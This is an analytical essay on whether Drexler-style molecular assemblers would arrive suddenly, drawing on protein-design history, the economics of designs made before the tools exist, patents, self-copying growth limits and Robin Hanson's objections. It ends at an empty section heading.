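Designing, making and testing proteins advanced together. Before the researchers in the 2023 study used AlphaFold to select new binders, they reanalyzed an earlier project whose lab tests had shown which designs worked. The analysis suggested that AlphaFold could have improved the selection considerably. They could learn this only because the earlier team had also made and tested the designs that failed. Robots and faster screening methods also let laboratories test far more designs than they could in the 1980s.

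Over several decades, however, laboratories did accumulate the measured structures of many natural proteins in public databases. Gao and colleagues attribute the success of deep learning in protein design to this accumulated data. The rapid improvement after 2021 resembles the burst Drexler described, because a new tool suddenly made an existing stock of data much more valuable. But the data were measurements of real proteins, and nobody can collect similar measurements of machines that do not yet exist.

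If the tool is the bottleneck, as it is with assemblers, unbuilt designs can accumulate. The history of proteins therefore does not rule out a burst, but it does suggest that many of the waiting designs would fail. Drexler's remark about a low success rate works well for proteins because designers can test thousands and keep the good ones. Suppose 100 designs in a stock of 10,000 assembler designs would work, but nobody could tell which until the tool arrived. If engineers could then build and test thousands of designs a week, they would find the good ones within weeks. If each test took a month and they could run only ten at a time, testing the whole stock would take more than eighty years. They would find the first good designs much sooner, though, and could use what they learned to skip many of the rest.

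Better design software also makes a stock of finished designs less important. If a designer can get a working binder within weeks, finishing the design ten years before the tool arrives brings the product forward by only those weeks. Designs made in advance would then explain little of any burst of products that followed the tool.

The history of protein design also bears on whether people will design things long before they can build them. Drexler noted in 1981 that "the longer the expected wait, however, the less the interest". Protein engineering had its own journal by 1986 and has since grown into a large field, while nobody had produced a complete assembler design by 2004. Protein designers could also test their work and expected it to have medical and industrial uses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of waiting. Still, we would expect this difference if people mostly design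 things they can soon make.

### From a working protein to a product

The jump in prediction accuracy and design success has not yet led to a similar jump in products. In February 2026 Gao and colleagues listed 19 designed proteins that researchers had tested in animals. Only three had a registered clinical trial:

- A COVID-19 vaccine, in which a designed protein cage displays part of the virus's spike protein, had completed its final trials and won approval.
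- A protein that imitates the immune signals IL-2 and IL-15, first reported in 2019, had completed a phase I trial, the first stage of testing in people.
- A protein that directs modified immune cells to brain tumours had a phase I trial that was not yet recruiting.

The vaccine was in trials before RFdiffusion existed, so its approval is not evidence that generative design has brought products to market faster. In January 2026, *Molecular Survival Strategies Against Kidney Filtration* still described the clinical use of designed proteins as in its "nascent stages".

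A protein can bind its target well and still make a poor drug. Designed binders are usually less than a tenth the size of an antibody, and the kidneys filter out proteins that small quickly. According to Gao and colleagues, an unmodified binder typically has a half-life of about ten minutes in the body, whereas antibodies often last for weeks. Designers can attach the binder to something larger, but then they have to test the new combination.

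The immune system may also attack an unfamiliar protein. In one experiment, 5 of 30 mice made antibodies against a designed protein that imitates the immune signal IL-21. Animal tests cannot establish how people will react. A drug from a similar class of small engineered proteins was withdrawn after patients developed antibodies and inflammation inside the eye. A protein that avoids these problems must still work as a treatment, and nearly 90% of drug candidates that enter phase I trials fail.

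Manufacturing a designed protein takes further work. *Scalable Production of a De Novo SARS-CoV-2 Antiviral Miniprotein in Escherichia coli*, a paper from September 2026, was still about how to make one designed COVID-19 drug in quantity. It describes the inability to design, produce and deploy such drugs rapidly as a critical gap that the pandemic exposed.

It is too early to judge how many drugs the new methods will produce. RFdiffusion became public only in 2023, and a drug designed with it that year could easily still be in trials even if everything had gone well. But the delay already shows that *b*, the time needed to build, test and scale up a product, can be years even when making the first sample takes only days or weeks.

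That time varies greatly between uses. Ai and colleagues note that engineered enzymes were in washing powder by the late 1980s, less than a decade after the field began. Engineers had modified natural enzymes to withstand heat and oxidation, which was easier than designing new ones. A detergent enzyme also does not have to survive in the bloodstream or cure a disease. If a single advance made many proteins designable in the same year, the detergents might reach shops long before the drugs reached patients.

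Drexler's ultimate aim was to build machines. In 1981 he wrote that anyone who denied that proteins could lead to advanced molecular machinery had to defend at least one of three claims: that protein design would remain infeasible, that proteins could not form complex machines, or that protein machines could not build a tougher second generation. Protein designers have refuted the first. On the second, they have made cages, pores and switches, but Ai and colleagues still describe sophisticated molecular motors as something the field hopes to design. Some artificial protein walkers can step along a track, but only when someone adds the right chemicals to trigger each step. Nobody has tested the third by building a second generation with protein machines, and CBN Nano Technologies' experiments on silicon do not use proteins.

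## How a stock of designs becomes finished products

Protein designers usually learn within weeks whether a design works, and they can hope to sell it within years. Someone designing a product for an assembler can't test or sell it until the assembler exists. The argument for sudden arrival nevertheless depends on the assumption that many people will make such designs, and that the remaining work will be quick once assemblers arrive.

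### Who pays for designs that nobody can build

Drexler expected competition to supply the designs, but *Engines of Creation* also gives reasons to expect companies to wait. He observed that engineers' training, colleagues and employers push them towards systems they can build with technology that exists or soon will. Even a long project like the space shuttle needs a cutoff date for adding new developments to the basic design. Few engineers considered space stations before rockets reached orbit, and few mathematicians studied what computers could do until somebody had built one. Drexler mentioned these cases to explain why so few people had looked into nanotechnology, but they also suggest that stocks of designs stay small until the tool they depend on is nearly available.

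Patent law gives companies another reason to wait. Nick Szabo explains in *Falsifiable design* (2007) that to get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for another engineer in the field to build it and make it work, a requirement called enablement. Building it may be expensive, but it can't require a research project in its own right. The description must be much more detailed in chemistry and biology, where results are hard to predict, than in software or ordinary mechanics. Szabo pointed out that nobody had been able to build an assembler from *Nanosystems*. In the comments, he added that venture capitalists won't invest in things that can't be built soon, and that charities like the Foresight Institute had little money for such work.

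Some early designs get patents. In March 2010 Robert Freitas received one for a tool to build diamond by mechanically positioned chemistry. Peterson, in *Freitas awarded first mechanosynthesis patent*, believed it was the first patent on this kind of chemistry. To make the tool, a technician would fix specially made molecules upside down to a surface, grow a diamond handle around each one from vapour, and break the handle off with the molecule attached. People already knew how to grow diamond from vapour, so Freitas could describe how to make the tool as well as the tool itself. He did the work as a contractor for a company called Zyvex, which received the rights to the patent, so at least one company has paid for design-ahead.

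However, a patent can expire before anyone is able to use it. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamondoid Mechanosynthesis Patent Pending*, Freitas filed his full application in February 2005. American patents normally last twenty years from filing, so without an extension his would have expired in February 2025. In 2026, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies published their experiments placing carbon on silicon.

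*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) tested whether long delays before sale discourage companies from doing research. The paper examined cancer drugs because companies usually have to show that patients live longer, which takes more time when patients have many years to live. From 1973 to 2011, nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, about 10% of whom survived five years. Just over 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survived that long. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, which takes even longer to show.

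The pattern disappeared among cancers for which regulators accept an earlier sign of benefit than survival, which suggests that it wasn't caused by a shortage of good ideas for treating early cancer. Long delays also reduced privately funded trials more than publicly funded ones. The study couldn't separate the effect of patents from the effect of impatient managers, but either would discourage a company from designing for assemblers. Such a company would also face a wait of unknown length, while the drug companies knew roughly how long their trials would take.

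Patents reward late designs. Suppose a patent lasts twenty years and a product takes ten years to build, test and get approved once the tool needed to make it exists. A company that files its design on the day the tool arrives gets ten years of protected sales. If it files five years earlier, it gets five years, and if it files ten years earlier, it gets none. A company that waits may find that a rival has filed first, so competition pushes companies to start somewhat early, but it gives them little reason to start decades early.

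The company also has to guess what kind of tool will arrive. Suppose a design would be worth $100 million when the tool arrives in fifteen years, and the company discounts future money at 10% a year. The design is worth about $24 million today if it is certain to suit the tool. If four kinds of tool are equally likely and the design suits only one, it is worth about $6 million. Two years before the tool arrives, when everyone knows which kind it will be, a design that suits it is worth about $83 million.

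Governments might start earlier. A defence ministry that fears a rival's weapons does not need a patent, and it can pay for work that no investor would fund. It would also keep the designs secret, so a large stock could build up without outsiders knowing.

The writer Damien Broderick asked who would fund a technology that might destroy the profits of the industries paying for it. Robin Hanson replied on a mailing list in January 2000 that industry would certainly develop a cheap way to turn lead into gold if it could, and that no single company controlled enough of manufacturing to suppress a machine that replaced most of it. This is a good reason to expect funding for the machine, which its maker can sell as soon as it works, but a weaker reason to expect funding for product designs, which are worth nothing until someone else builds the machine.

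### What people had designed by 2000

Other messages on the list that month show that supporters of design-ahead thought they had done little of it. Fourteen years after Drexler called the process almost certain, Joseph Sterlynne (2000), in a message headed *Design-ahead*, asked how to begin "serious design-ahead now" and whether an informal group, a website or an institute should organise it.

Robert Bradbury, another supporter, replied that "three design-aheads isn't a lot". He often wondered why nobody had produced a complete atom-by-atom design of Drexler's prototype assembler, and suspected that interest had shifted from designing machines to discussing their consequences. The day before, he had written that simulated designs from the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing would probably work, but that nobody had the assembler to build them. He had the impression that the Foresight Institute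 had spent most of its energy on surviving and recruiting supporters.

Bradbury proposed Nano@home, which would borrow computing time from volunteers. It would copy SETI@home, whose members lent their idle computers to the search for signals from alien civilisations. Volunteers don't need a patent or a return on investment, so the project could avoid the funding problem. But as Bradbury said, someone first had to write the software.

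Freitas and Merkle later spent three years modelling a set of nine molecular tools for building with carbon, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Mechanosynthesis toolset is important new step toward the nanofactory*. Like Freitas's patent, this work could help engineers make the general fabrication tool, but it added no design for a finished product to the stock.

None of this disproves Drexler's prediction, which concerned the last few years before assemblers worked. The size of the stock of designs would depend on how much warning companies had. With three years' warning, the three hypothetical products from the first section, which needed two, five and ten years of design, would arrive one, three and eight years after the tool. All three would arrive one year after the tool only if companies had at least ten years' warning.

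### How fast waiting designs become buildable

Even a very large stock need not produce a burst. A simple model, meant as an illustration and not as a forecast, shows why. Rate every tool on a scale of capability *c* from 0 to 100. Let *n*(*c*) be the number of waiting designs, per point on the scale, that need capability *c*. As tools improve, designs become buildable at this rate:

designs per year = *n*(*c*) × (points of capability gained per year)

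The table applies this to four imaginary stocks of 1,000 designs each.

| What the designs need | How the tools improve | What becomes buildable |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 2 points a year | 20 designs a year for 50 years |
| Capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100 | From 20 to 100 in one year | 800 designs in that year |
| Capability 50, for every design | 2 points a year from 0 | Nothing for 25 years, then all 1,000 |
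| Between 45 and 55 for half of them, the rest spread evenly over the remaining scale | 2 points a year | About 11 a year, rising to 100 a year for five years in the middle |

In the first case, a stock ten times larger would give 200 designs a year instead of 20, but the rate would still be steady. A burst needs either a sudden improvement in the tools, which Hanson doubts will happen, or many designs that need about the same capability. In the last case, which has a partial threshold, designs are released at about nine times the usual rate for a few years.

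A single scale doesn't account for products that may need many separate abilities at once. Suppose assemblers will eventually perform twenty reactions, chemists master one each year, and each design needs ten of the twenty, chosen at random. After ten years almost none of the designs are buildable, and after fifteen years fewer than 2% are. The nineteenth reaction brings the total to half, and the twentieth makes the other half buildable, because half of all the designs use it. If each design needed only two reactions, about a quarter would be buildable after ten years, and the last reaction would add only a tenth of all designs.

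So complicated products could arrive in a burst even if the tools improved steadily. This is a better argument for a burst than the number of designs waiting to be built. But it assumes that designers choose reactions without regard to difficulty. If they knew which reactions would probably come last, they would try to avoid them, and more designs would become buildable early.

Another possible threshold is showing that mechanically positioned chemistry works. Szabo thought this might be mostly the one big chemical uncertainty in Drexler's proposals, and that the mechanical and software engineering they also require is much more predictable. If so, showing that the chemistry works could make most of the stock buildable at about the same time, although Szabo also thought it could easily turn out not to work at all. So far, experimenters have had to settle the question one reaction and one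 surface at a time. If progress continues like this, simple designs will become buildable first, and complicated ones only when the last reactions they need have been shown to work.

### From a buildable design to something people can buy

Suppose a product needs five years of design and then ten years of building, testing, scaling up and approval. If the design is already finished when the tool for building it arrives, customers can buy the product ten years later instead of fifteen. Finishing the design twenty years before the tool arrives saves no more time than finishing it the day before.

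Those ten years may have little to do with manufacturing. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials, both published in 2011. The trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread took three years. The trial of a treatment for early cancer took eighteen, because researchers had to follow the men for a median of about nine years to measure survival. Faster manufacturing would not have shortened either trial by much. Regulators could shorten such trials by accepting an earlier measure of benefit, if doctors trusted that it predicted survival.

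Products can arrive in a burst even after a long wait. If 1,000 designs become buildable on the same day and each takes exactly ten years to reach the market, all 1,000 products arrive together, though they would surprise few people after ten years of warning. If the waits instead range evenly from one year to twenty-one, about fifty products arrive each year. Shared bottlenecks also spread products out. If all 1,000 needed approval from an agency that could examine forty a year, the last approval would come after twenty-five years.

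Companies could do some of this work before the tool arrives, such as training staff, finding customers and agreeing with regulators on what tests a product must pass. But they could not start the tests that need a real sample, and for drugs, aircraft and many other products those tests take up much of the development time.

### How quickly assemblers could copy themselves

Drexler expected production to be fast mainly because assemblers could build more assemblers. He estimated that a system of a billion atoms, placing a million atoms a second, could copy itself in a thousand seconds. If every copy also made copies, the number would double every thousand seconds and reach 2³⁶, or over 68 billion, after ten hours, compared with thirty-six new machines if only the first one made copies.

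If the machines were mostly carbon, all 68 billion would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams. But if they kept doubling, they would weigh a ton after about eight more hours. Drexler calculated that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but noted that the bottle of chemicals would run out long before then.

Feedstock would also limit growth when there were far fewer machines. During the last doubling before their combined mass reached a ton, the machines would have to take in half a ton of suitable chemicals in 17 minutes, and someone would have to deliver them evenly to every machine. Drexler counted the equipment for processing raw chemicals as part of the machine. If the machines instead needed a part that only an ordinary factory could make, they could multiply no faster than the factory supplied it. Drexler saw this dependence as a useful safeguard because it would keep self-copying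 machines under control.

Heat is another limit. If fixing each atom in place released one electronvolt, less than a third of the energy of a typical bond between carbon atoms, the same half-ton doubling would give off about four megawatts, as much as two thousand domestic heaters. Removing that much heat is possible in a chemical plant but not in a bottle on a bench.

Drexler considered a similar problem with a flat sheet of assembler arms. If each arm placed a million atoms a second, the sheet would take about an hour to add the thickness of a piece of paper and more than a year to build a slab a metre thick. He estimated that if the arms worked fast enough to build the slab in a day, the heat from each square metre could cook hundreds of steaks at once and might damage the machinery. He proposed making small blocks in many places and having larger machines put them together, so that most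 of the heat would be released away from the building site.

The copying calculation also assumes that every copy works. Suppose a single misplaced atom among the billion would ruin a machine. With one error in ten billion placements, about 90% of copies would work, and after ten hours there would be about 11 billion machines instead of 68 billion. With one error in a billion, only about 37% would work, and there would be about 80,000 machines. With one in a hundred million, almost no copies would work and the population would hardly grow. These figures are pessimistic, because a sensible designer would make machines that tolerate some misplaced atoms. Still, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies failed in 7% of their carbon transfers on prepared silicon, a rate far higher than any of these.

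Speed matters less than accuracy. A system that placed only a thousand atoms a second would copy itself in about twelve days, and the copies descended from one such machine would together weigh a ton after about two years. Drexler's estimate of speed could therefore be much too high, and this would still be a very fast way to create an industry.

Bacteria in good conditions divide about as quickly as Drexler's machines would copy themselves. Yet in September 2026, researchers were still working out how to use bacteria to make one designed COVID-19 drug in quantity.

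### Could the revolution take two weeks?

A 1996 collection on nanotechnology, edited by B. C. Crandall, includes a chapter with the phrase "Two-Week Revolution" in its title. Drexler's figures can be used to check that timescale. If the first assembler worked on a Monday, by his arithmetic it could multiply into a ton of assemblers by Tuesday. If a large stock of product designs were ready, the assemblers' owners could load the designs and spend the rest of the two weeks making products.

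Drexler described how one such product might grow. An operator lowers a base plate into a vat and floods it with assemblers. A small computer on the plate holds the plans for a rocket engine, and the assemblers link up around it into a scaffold in the engine's shape. Pumps then bring in fuel and raw material and carry away heat while the assemblers build the engine from diamond fibre, sapphire and other materials. The finished engine weighs less than a tenth as much as a metal one. The work takes less than a day, and at that rate a factory could make several versions of the engine within two weeks.

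But nobody would yet know whether the engine worked. Engineers would have to fire it, inspect it, find out why it failed and correct the design. Suppose simulation had missed twenty faults, each hiding the next, so the engineers could find only one at a time. If building, testing and correcting took a day per fault, they would finish in twenty days; at a month per fault, they would need twenty months. If testing took up most of that month, cutting the building time from a day to an hour would save little time.

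A new product also hasn't yet benefited from the learning curve, the usual fall in cost and faults as a factory gains experience. Workers discover which parts jam, which tests miss defects and which steps are unnecessary. Nobody can learn these things before the product is made, however old its design is. The assemblers would also be new, so when a product failed, engineers might not know whether the fault lay in the design or the assembler.

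This objection is weaker if copies are nearly free, because engineers can then build a thousand variants and test them side by side. They can correct a fault by changing a file, without making new moulds or machine tools. If many designs fail because of one error in the simulation program, correcting that error could repair them all at once. Where machines can run quick tests, debugging might take days instead of months. A new computer chip or a stronger cable might pass its first tests very soon after the tool arrives.

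Other faults take time to appear. A bearing may wear out after five years, and a medical implant may cause an immune reaction after several months. Engineers can speed up some tests with extra heat or load, but only if they understand how the fault develops. Testing ten thousand copies of an implant instead of ten would reveal rare problems sooner, but it would not speed up a slow reaction. A fortnight therefore seems possible for some simple products but far too short for most products that people's lives depend on.

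Designers could do some of the debugging early. Szabo proposed that anyone offering a design for future technology should list every assumption that no laboratory has tested, and experiments that could test it. Large engineering programmes do something similar to catch bad ideas before spending much on them. A reader of his essay cited Robert Zubrin's Mars Direct plan, in which astronauts would make their return fuel partly from the Martian atmosphere. Making the fuel looked like the riskiest part of the plan but was easy to test. A stock of designs with most of its assumptions already tested would need much less work after the tool arrived. However, the tests cost money, which again raises the question of who would pay.

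### When a general factory beats a specialised one

Even when a product works, an assembler may not be the cheapest way to make it. Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* compares general factories with general-purpose computers. A chip built for one task is faster than a computer and uses less energy and fewer transistors. Computers still replaced most such chips in signal processing, because they could be mass-produced cheaply and programming one was usually easier than designing a new chip. General factories would likewise replace specialized ones only if the savings on design and retooling, and from mass-producing the factories themselves, outweighed the extra time, energy and materials they used.

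Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a specialised factory that makes a product for $5 each, or $100,000 preparing a general factory that makes it for $8 each. The general factory is cheaper for up to 3.3 million units, and the specialised one above that. If improvements cut the general factory's cost to $6 per unit, the break-even point rises to 9.9 million units. General factories would then take over spare parts and short production runs first, and mass-produced goods later. Products would therefore arrive at different times even if their designs had become buildable at the same time.

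Hanson also points out that generality is a matter of degree. One general factory might make most consumer goods, another most household furniture, and a third most kinds of mattress. The mattress factory would allow few of the waiting designs to be built.

Hanson's scenarios build up in steps. Manufacturers first become able to put some atoms where they want them. General factories then replace most specialised ones, and later become small and automatic enough to work in or near people's homes. This last step requires debugging to become largely automatic too, because the machines must diagnose and repair their own problems with hardly any human help. Hanson expects that hobbyists would then design products the way they write programs for personal computers, and that people might share stolen designs. Hobbyists would add to the stock of designs without payment, but theft would give companies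 less reason to add to it.

If these local factories became so cheap that they usually stood idle, as home computers do, the main costs of many goods would be design, marketing and regulation. With design-ahead, a company would have finished only the design in advance, and would still have to satisfy regulators and persuade people to buy the product.

Hanson's most radical scenario adds factories that copy themselves in much less than a year. He thinks such factories would be very hard to design and that the milder scenarios are more likely, but he accepts that the first company or military power to have them could gain a large and sudden advantage. How sudden the advantage was would depend on how fast the factories copied themselves, how far the first group was ahead of its rivals, and whether design-ahead had left product designs ready for the factories to use.

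The advantage of owning self-copying factories would depend on how much production cost just before they arrived. If they cut the cost of a product from $100 to $1, their owner could sell it for a hundredth of competitors' prices. If ordinary general factories had already brought the cost down to $5, the advantage would be only fivefold, and products made from many of the waiting designs would already be on sale.

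## Robin Hanson's objection that no mechanism is given

Assemblers could copy themselves in minutes, but only after somebody had built a good one. The third premise of the argument for sudden arrival is that this general tool will itself arrive abruptly, or that it will improve steadily past a threshold that many designs share. In a 2013 critique on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson objected that Drexler had given no reason to expect full nanotechnology to appear suddenly.

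Hanson called Drexler one of his heroes and thought that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong. He accepted that physical law allows factories not much bigger than their products, making goods that cost little more than their energy, cooling and raw materials. But physical law describes only the end point. People must first develop a wide range of intermediate capabilities, and physics is little help in predicting how fast they will do so. Drexler's conclusions about the end point would be correct whether technology reached those limits in a few centuries, at today's rate of improvement, or slowed tenfold and took millennia.

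The only support for suddenness that Hanson found in Drexler's book *Radical Abundance* was that people who had full nanotechnology could do many things quickly. He warned against confusing "a clear vision with a short distance", and compared Drexler's argument to reasoning from the speed of jet planes. Jets can circle the world fast, but that hardly meant that the first nation with any industry could take over the world. Jets came long after the first factories, when many countries already had industry.

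Unlike a jet, an assembler could build another assembler, so production could grow much faster once the first one worked. This weakens the comparison, but it does not shorten the wait for the first assembler or remove the cruder tools that come before it.

### How much weight the estimate can bear

Hanson guessed that people had come 10 to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, with no noticeable acceleration. He concluded that one to three centuries remained, and asked for more expert estimates.

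If people covered a fraction *f* of the distance in 27 years and continue at the same rate, the time left is 27 × (1 − *f*)/*f* years. That gives 243 years for 10% and 63 years for 30%, roughly the range Hanson stated. The table also covers the case where the rate doubles every 27 years.

| Share of the way covered by 2013 | Years left at a constant rate | Years left if the rate doubles every 27 years |
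|---|---|---|
| 5% | 513 | 92 |
| 10% | 243 | 66 |
| 20% | 108 | 43 |
| 30% | 63 | 30 |
| 50% | 27 | 16 |

Hanson's remark about acceleration does not rule out the last column. If the rate had been doubling every 27 years, people would have made about 40% more progress in the second half of the period than in the first. Someone who can only estimate the total at between 10 and 30% could easily miss that difference.

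The percentage also depends on how progress is measured. Suppose the goal were a machine of a billion precisely placed atoms and the best existing structure had a thousand. Engineers would be a millionth of the way there if progress were counted in atoms, but a third of the way if it were counted in factors of ten. The estimate therefore mainly illustrates that ordinary progress could take a very long time. It is weak evidence for any particular date, and it cannot rule out a sharp acceleration later.

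### What supporters expected in 2000

Hanson had raised a similar complaint thirteen years earlier on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed future technologies. In January 2000, Broderick (2000) argued in *the economics of transition to nanotech* that every stage of development had to be profitable, since investors could always put their money into something else. He expected assemblers to develop as computers had, starting as enormous machines for governments and repeatedly falling in price by a factor of ten until students owned them. He wrote that nobody expected assemblers to reach discount stores overnight, although he foresaw large jolts as well as small ones.

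Robert Bradbury thought that a lack of designs would delay progress more than a lack of assemblers. He wrote that having an assembler tomorrow would not improve his life, because he had nothing to build with it. Eugene Leitl replied that a finished structure might be stable even if no sequence of steps could produce it, so a designer would have to simulate the building process as well as the product. He expected each improvement in the tools to add to the structures they could build, so on his account designs would become buildable a few at a time.

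Other members argued about who would supply the designs. Ramez Naam expected that designs would take a great deal of paid work to create, debug and verify, so investors would insist on property rights. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, found it easy to imagine free, openly shared designs winning, because programmers who share their code improve it faster.

Sterlynne's reason to expect a sudden change was that a design for an artificial intelligence, or for copying a human mind into a computer, might need only basic assemblers. If somebody had such a design ready, the gradual economic transition that the others were discussing might never happen. But this argument still assumes a working assembler, and it depends on one extraordinary design being finished and correct.

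Hanson complained that nearly everyone who took such technologies seriously was a scientist or engineer relying on intuitions about society. He wrote that economists who understood growth could do better with standard methods, but that the idea of studying assemblers made them giggle.

### Better tools that help make better tools

*Engines of Creation* describes one possible mechanism. Drexler wrote that biochemists still had to borrow complex molecular machines from cells, but that advanced molecular machines would eventually let them build new ones as easily as engineers build washing machines. "Then progress will become swift and dramatic," he added. *Radical Abundance* likewise predicts an accelerating upward spiral of capabilities.

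How suddenly full nanotechnology arrives depends on how much each generation of tools shortens the work on the next. Suppose it is ten generations away and the first takes 20 years. If each generation takes 90% as long as the one before, all ten take about 130 years, and the last five take 48. If each takes half as long as the one before, all ten take 40 years, and the last five take little more than a year.

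People have used tools to make better tools for centuries, so this feedback already contributes to the ordinary rate of progress. Broderick had quoted a claim that miniaturisation raises output exponentially while inputs fall, and that economic history contains nothing like it. Hanson called this completely wrong, because standard economic growth is such a process. An argument for suddenness has to show that the feedback will become much stronger than it has been. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) proposed an economic test: a new technology can bring explosive growth only if it greatly raises the return on investment.

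Hanson's intermediate products would soften the change in the slower case, because companies would have years to sell what each generation of tools could make. They would not in the faster case, because the last few generations would each be out of date within months. So far there is little sign of such a spiral in the experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, where molecular tools have placed carbon on silicon but have not made their own replacements.

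### Machines that copy themselves

Self-copying would be a much stronger feedback. Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, record a debate at the University of Nottingham about whether nanotechnology was a radical break or a continuation of earlier science. John Storrs Hall, chief scientist of the software company Nanorex, argued that productivity depends on how long a factory's equipment takes to produce an equal amount of new equipment. The Industrial Revolution shortened that time. He said that if a factory could copy itself in less than a day, many assumptions in economics would become invalid.

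David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, added that making large objects with atomic precision would take a number of machines approaching 10²³. Reaching that number from one machine takes about 76 doublings, which would take eleven weeks at one doubling a day or 76 years at one a year.

For this to happen, a minimum set of parts must be able to make all of its own parts from available materials. Hall said that a large self-copying machine is fairly easy to build if it gets its parts ready-made, but that making parts from raw materials is hard. He thought that precise control of atoms would make this step easier. Saul Tendler, a pharmacy researcher at Nottingham, answered that supporters had to show the chemistry. Richard Jones pointed out that diamond would not be enough, since Drexler's electrostatic motor also needs two metals and an insulator. The set must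 carry out another process for each additional material.

The physicist Philip Moriarty objected to the claim that no "showstoppers" had turned up, because nobody had yet done the most basic experiment, mechanically removing a hydrogen atom from a diamond surface. Hall replied that only proof of impossibility would count as a showstopper. Peter Feibelman, who had earlier questioned the simulations, said, "The problem is that there are no showstarters." CBN's experiments have since provided a few showstarters, but 21 years after the debate, the researchers are making chains of four carbon atoms, which are still far from a machine part.

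Self-sufficiency could also come gradually. If a factory made 90% of its parts by value at almost no cost and bought the rest, a copy would cost about a tenth as much as the original. At 99% it would cost about a hundredth. Factories would therefore get cheaper with each improvement, before any could copy itself completely. The last step would still matter, because after it the supply of bought parts would no longer limit growth.

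In *Social Implications of Nanotech*, Hanson (2003) made a similar point about general factories. If self-copying ones cost much more to design than ordinary ones, the ordinary ones might be plentiful before any self-copying factory appeared, and its arrival would then have little social effect. Self-copying might also come without generality. In January 2000 Bradbury expected programmable, self-copying biological machines within one to three years, but thought they would serve only as chemical factories or energy converters. By 2002 he thought a paper by Hall showed that nanotechnology did not need general-purpose self-copying.

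Hanson also estimated how much free factories would be worth. In July 2000 he put manufacturing at about 17% of the American economy and the share of income going to physical capital at about 20%. Multiplying the two gives roughly 3.5% of income, so making all manufacturing equipment free would be worth about one year of economic growth. This estimate counts only savings on things people already make. It leaves out new products, such as much stronger materials, and the labour that a fully automatic factory would save. Hanson accepted that cheaper labour would matter much more.

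### A threshold with nothing to sell below it

Arrival would also look abrupt if tools below a certain quality made nothing that anyone wanted to buy, because customers would see no products for decades and then a great many. But companies would have little reason to fund those decades of work, so the same condition would also tend to delay the arrival. Bradbury thought that very rich people would invest anyway, for bragging rights or because the idea was exciting, but the company he said he would eagerly fund expected to have an assembler within a year.

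Drexler had expected immediate rewards at every step, such as diamond fibre for aerospace companies. In July 2000 Yudkowsky suggested that the first atomically precise materials might cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, too much for anything except tiny computers, and that prices might then fall tenfold every year or so. He considered this gradual, and Hanson replied that this view was popular among nanotechnology specialists at the National Science Foundation. It is gradual only compared with an overnight change. At that rate, a price of a million dollars a gram would fall to a dollar a kilogram in about nine years. Companies would use the materials first in computers and last in cheap bulk goods, all within a decade.

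Some of the difficulty may also lie beyond the assembler. Fabulich (2000), in *No nanotech before AI*, compared assemblers with the machines that already lift steel and pour concrete. Nobody could give robots a pile of materials and a blueprint and get a skyscraper, and he expected the same problem with assemblers. Progress would then follow the pace of robotics, "unstoppably, but gradually". Hanson likewise doubted that anyone could build a bridge by throwing "nanodust" at a design. John Clark, another member of the list, had argued that atoms are much simpler to handle than the parts on an assembly line. That helps with making the parts of a bridge, but they still have to be joined on site. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) acknowledged the gap between a tiny fabricator and a useful product, and described earlier theoretical work on it as incomplete and fragmentary.

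Hanson assumes that the useful products on the way to nanotechnology come from tools that lead towards it. At Nottingham, Forrest argued that demand for better, cheaper objects would eventually push industry towards some form of atomically precise manufacturing. Jones disagreed. He thought demand was strongest for clean energy, medicine and computing, which other kinds of nanoscience could serve better, and that everyday objects were already cheap enough at IKEA. If Jones is right, sales of intermediate products will not pay for developing assemblers. But those products would still compete with the assembler's first products, which would make the jump smaller.

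### One concentrated project

A government or company could also pay for the whole route itself and sell nothing until the end. Outsiders would then see a sudden arrival even if the project's engineers had made steady progress. Drexler's 2013 book comes close to describing this mechanism. In a passage Hanson quotes, Drexler observes that competitors usually reach a technological threshold years apart. He argues that the late stages of developing and scaling up nanotechnology could go so fast that a lead of that length would produce a far greater difference in power.

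It is unclear whether money could buy such a lead. Hall said at Nottingham that progress was slow mainly because too few people were working on the problem. Tendler, answering a question about China, suspected that great advances in science depend more on intellect than on money. If progress is proportional to effort, ten times the effort would reduce Hanson's 63 to 243 years to about 6 to 24. If progress rises only with the square root of effort, because people duplicate work or wait for one another's results, the project would still take about 20 to 77 years.

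Yudkowsky raised the possibility of a single winner in January 2000. He argued that competition works well while everyone keeps playing, but that one complete victory would produce a stable dictatorship, so economics might apply only to the early stages. Hanson answered that economists can analyse a stable dictatorship too. Neither explained how one project would get so far ahead. If intermediate tools are useful, rivals will already own them and employ people who know how to improve them. A project is more likely to stay far ahead if nobody else sees any profit in the early stages, so the argument again depends on finding a threshold below which there is nothing to sell.

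### Automated engineering

In chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler described software that would take over more and more of an engineer's work. He expected that once assemblers had built much faster computers, this software would quickly bring many technologies to the limits of physical law. This could explain very fast progress after the first assemblers, but not the abrupt arrival of the assemblers themselves, because the faster computers would not exist until assemblers had built them. To explain that arrival, design software would have to become good enough while it still ran on ordinary computers.

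Bradbury thought a program that could design molecular machines would be "much, much more valuable" than an assembler. A reader of Hanson's 2013 critique accepted one to two centuries as a fair estimate if humans did the work, but expected faster progress if machine intelligence played a large part.

How much time automated engineering saves depends on how much of the remaining work is design. If design is half of that work and software reduces the time it takes to nothing, Hanson's 63 to 243 years become about 32 to 122. If design is 90%, they become about 6 to 24. The rest is laboratory work. Protein designers learned a great deal from designs that failed in the laboratory, which suggests that this share can be large.

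Better software would also speed up the design of intermediate tools, so their products would still appear first, but closer together. Hanson's sequence could then take decades instead of centuries. Of the five mechanisms, this one has the best evidence that part of it already works, because programs can now design proteins far more reliably than people could in 2013. But those programs learned from measured protein structures, and nobody has comparable data for diamond machinery.

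### Drexler's later statements on pace

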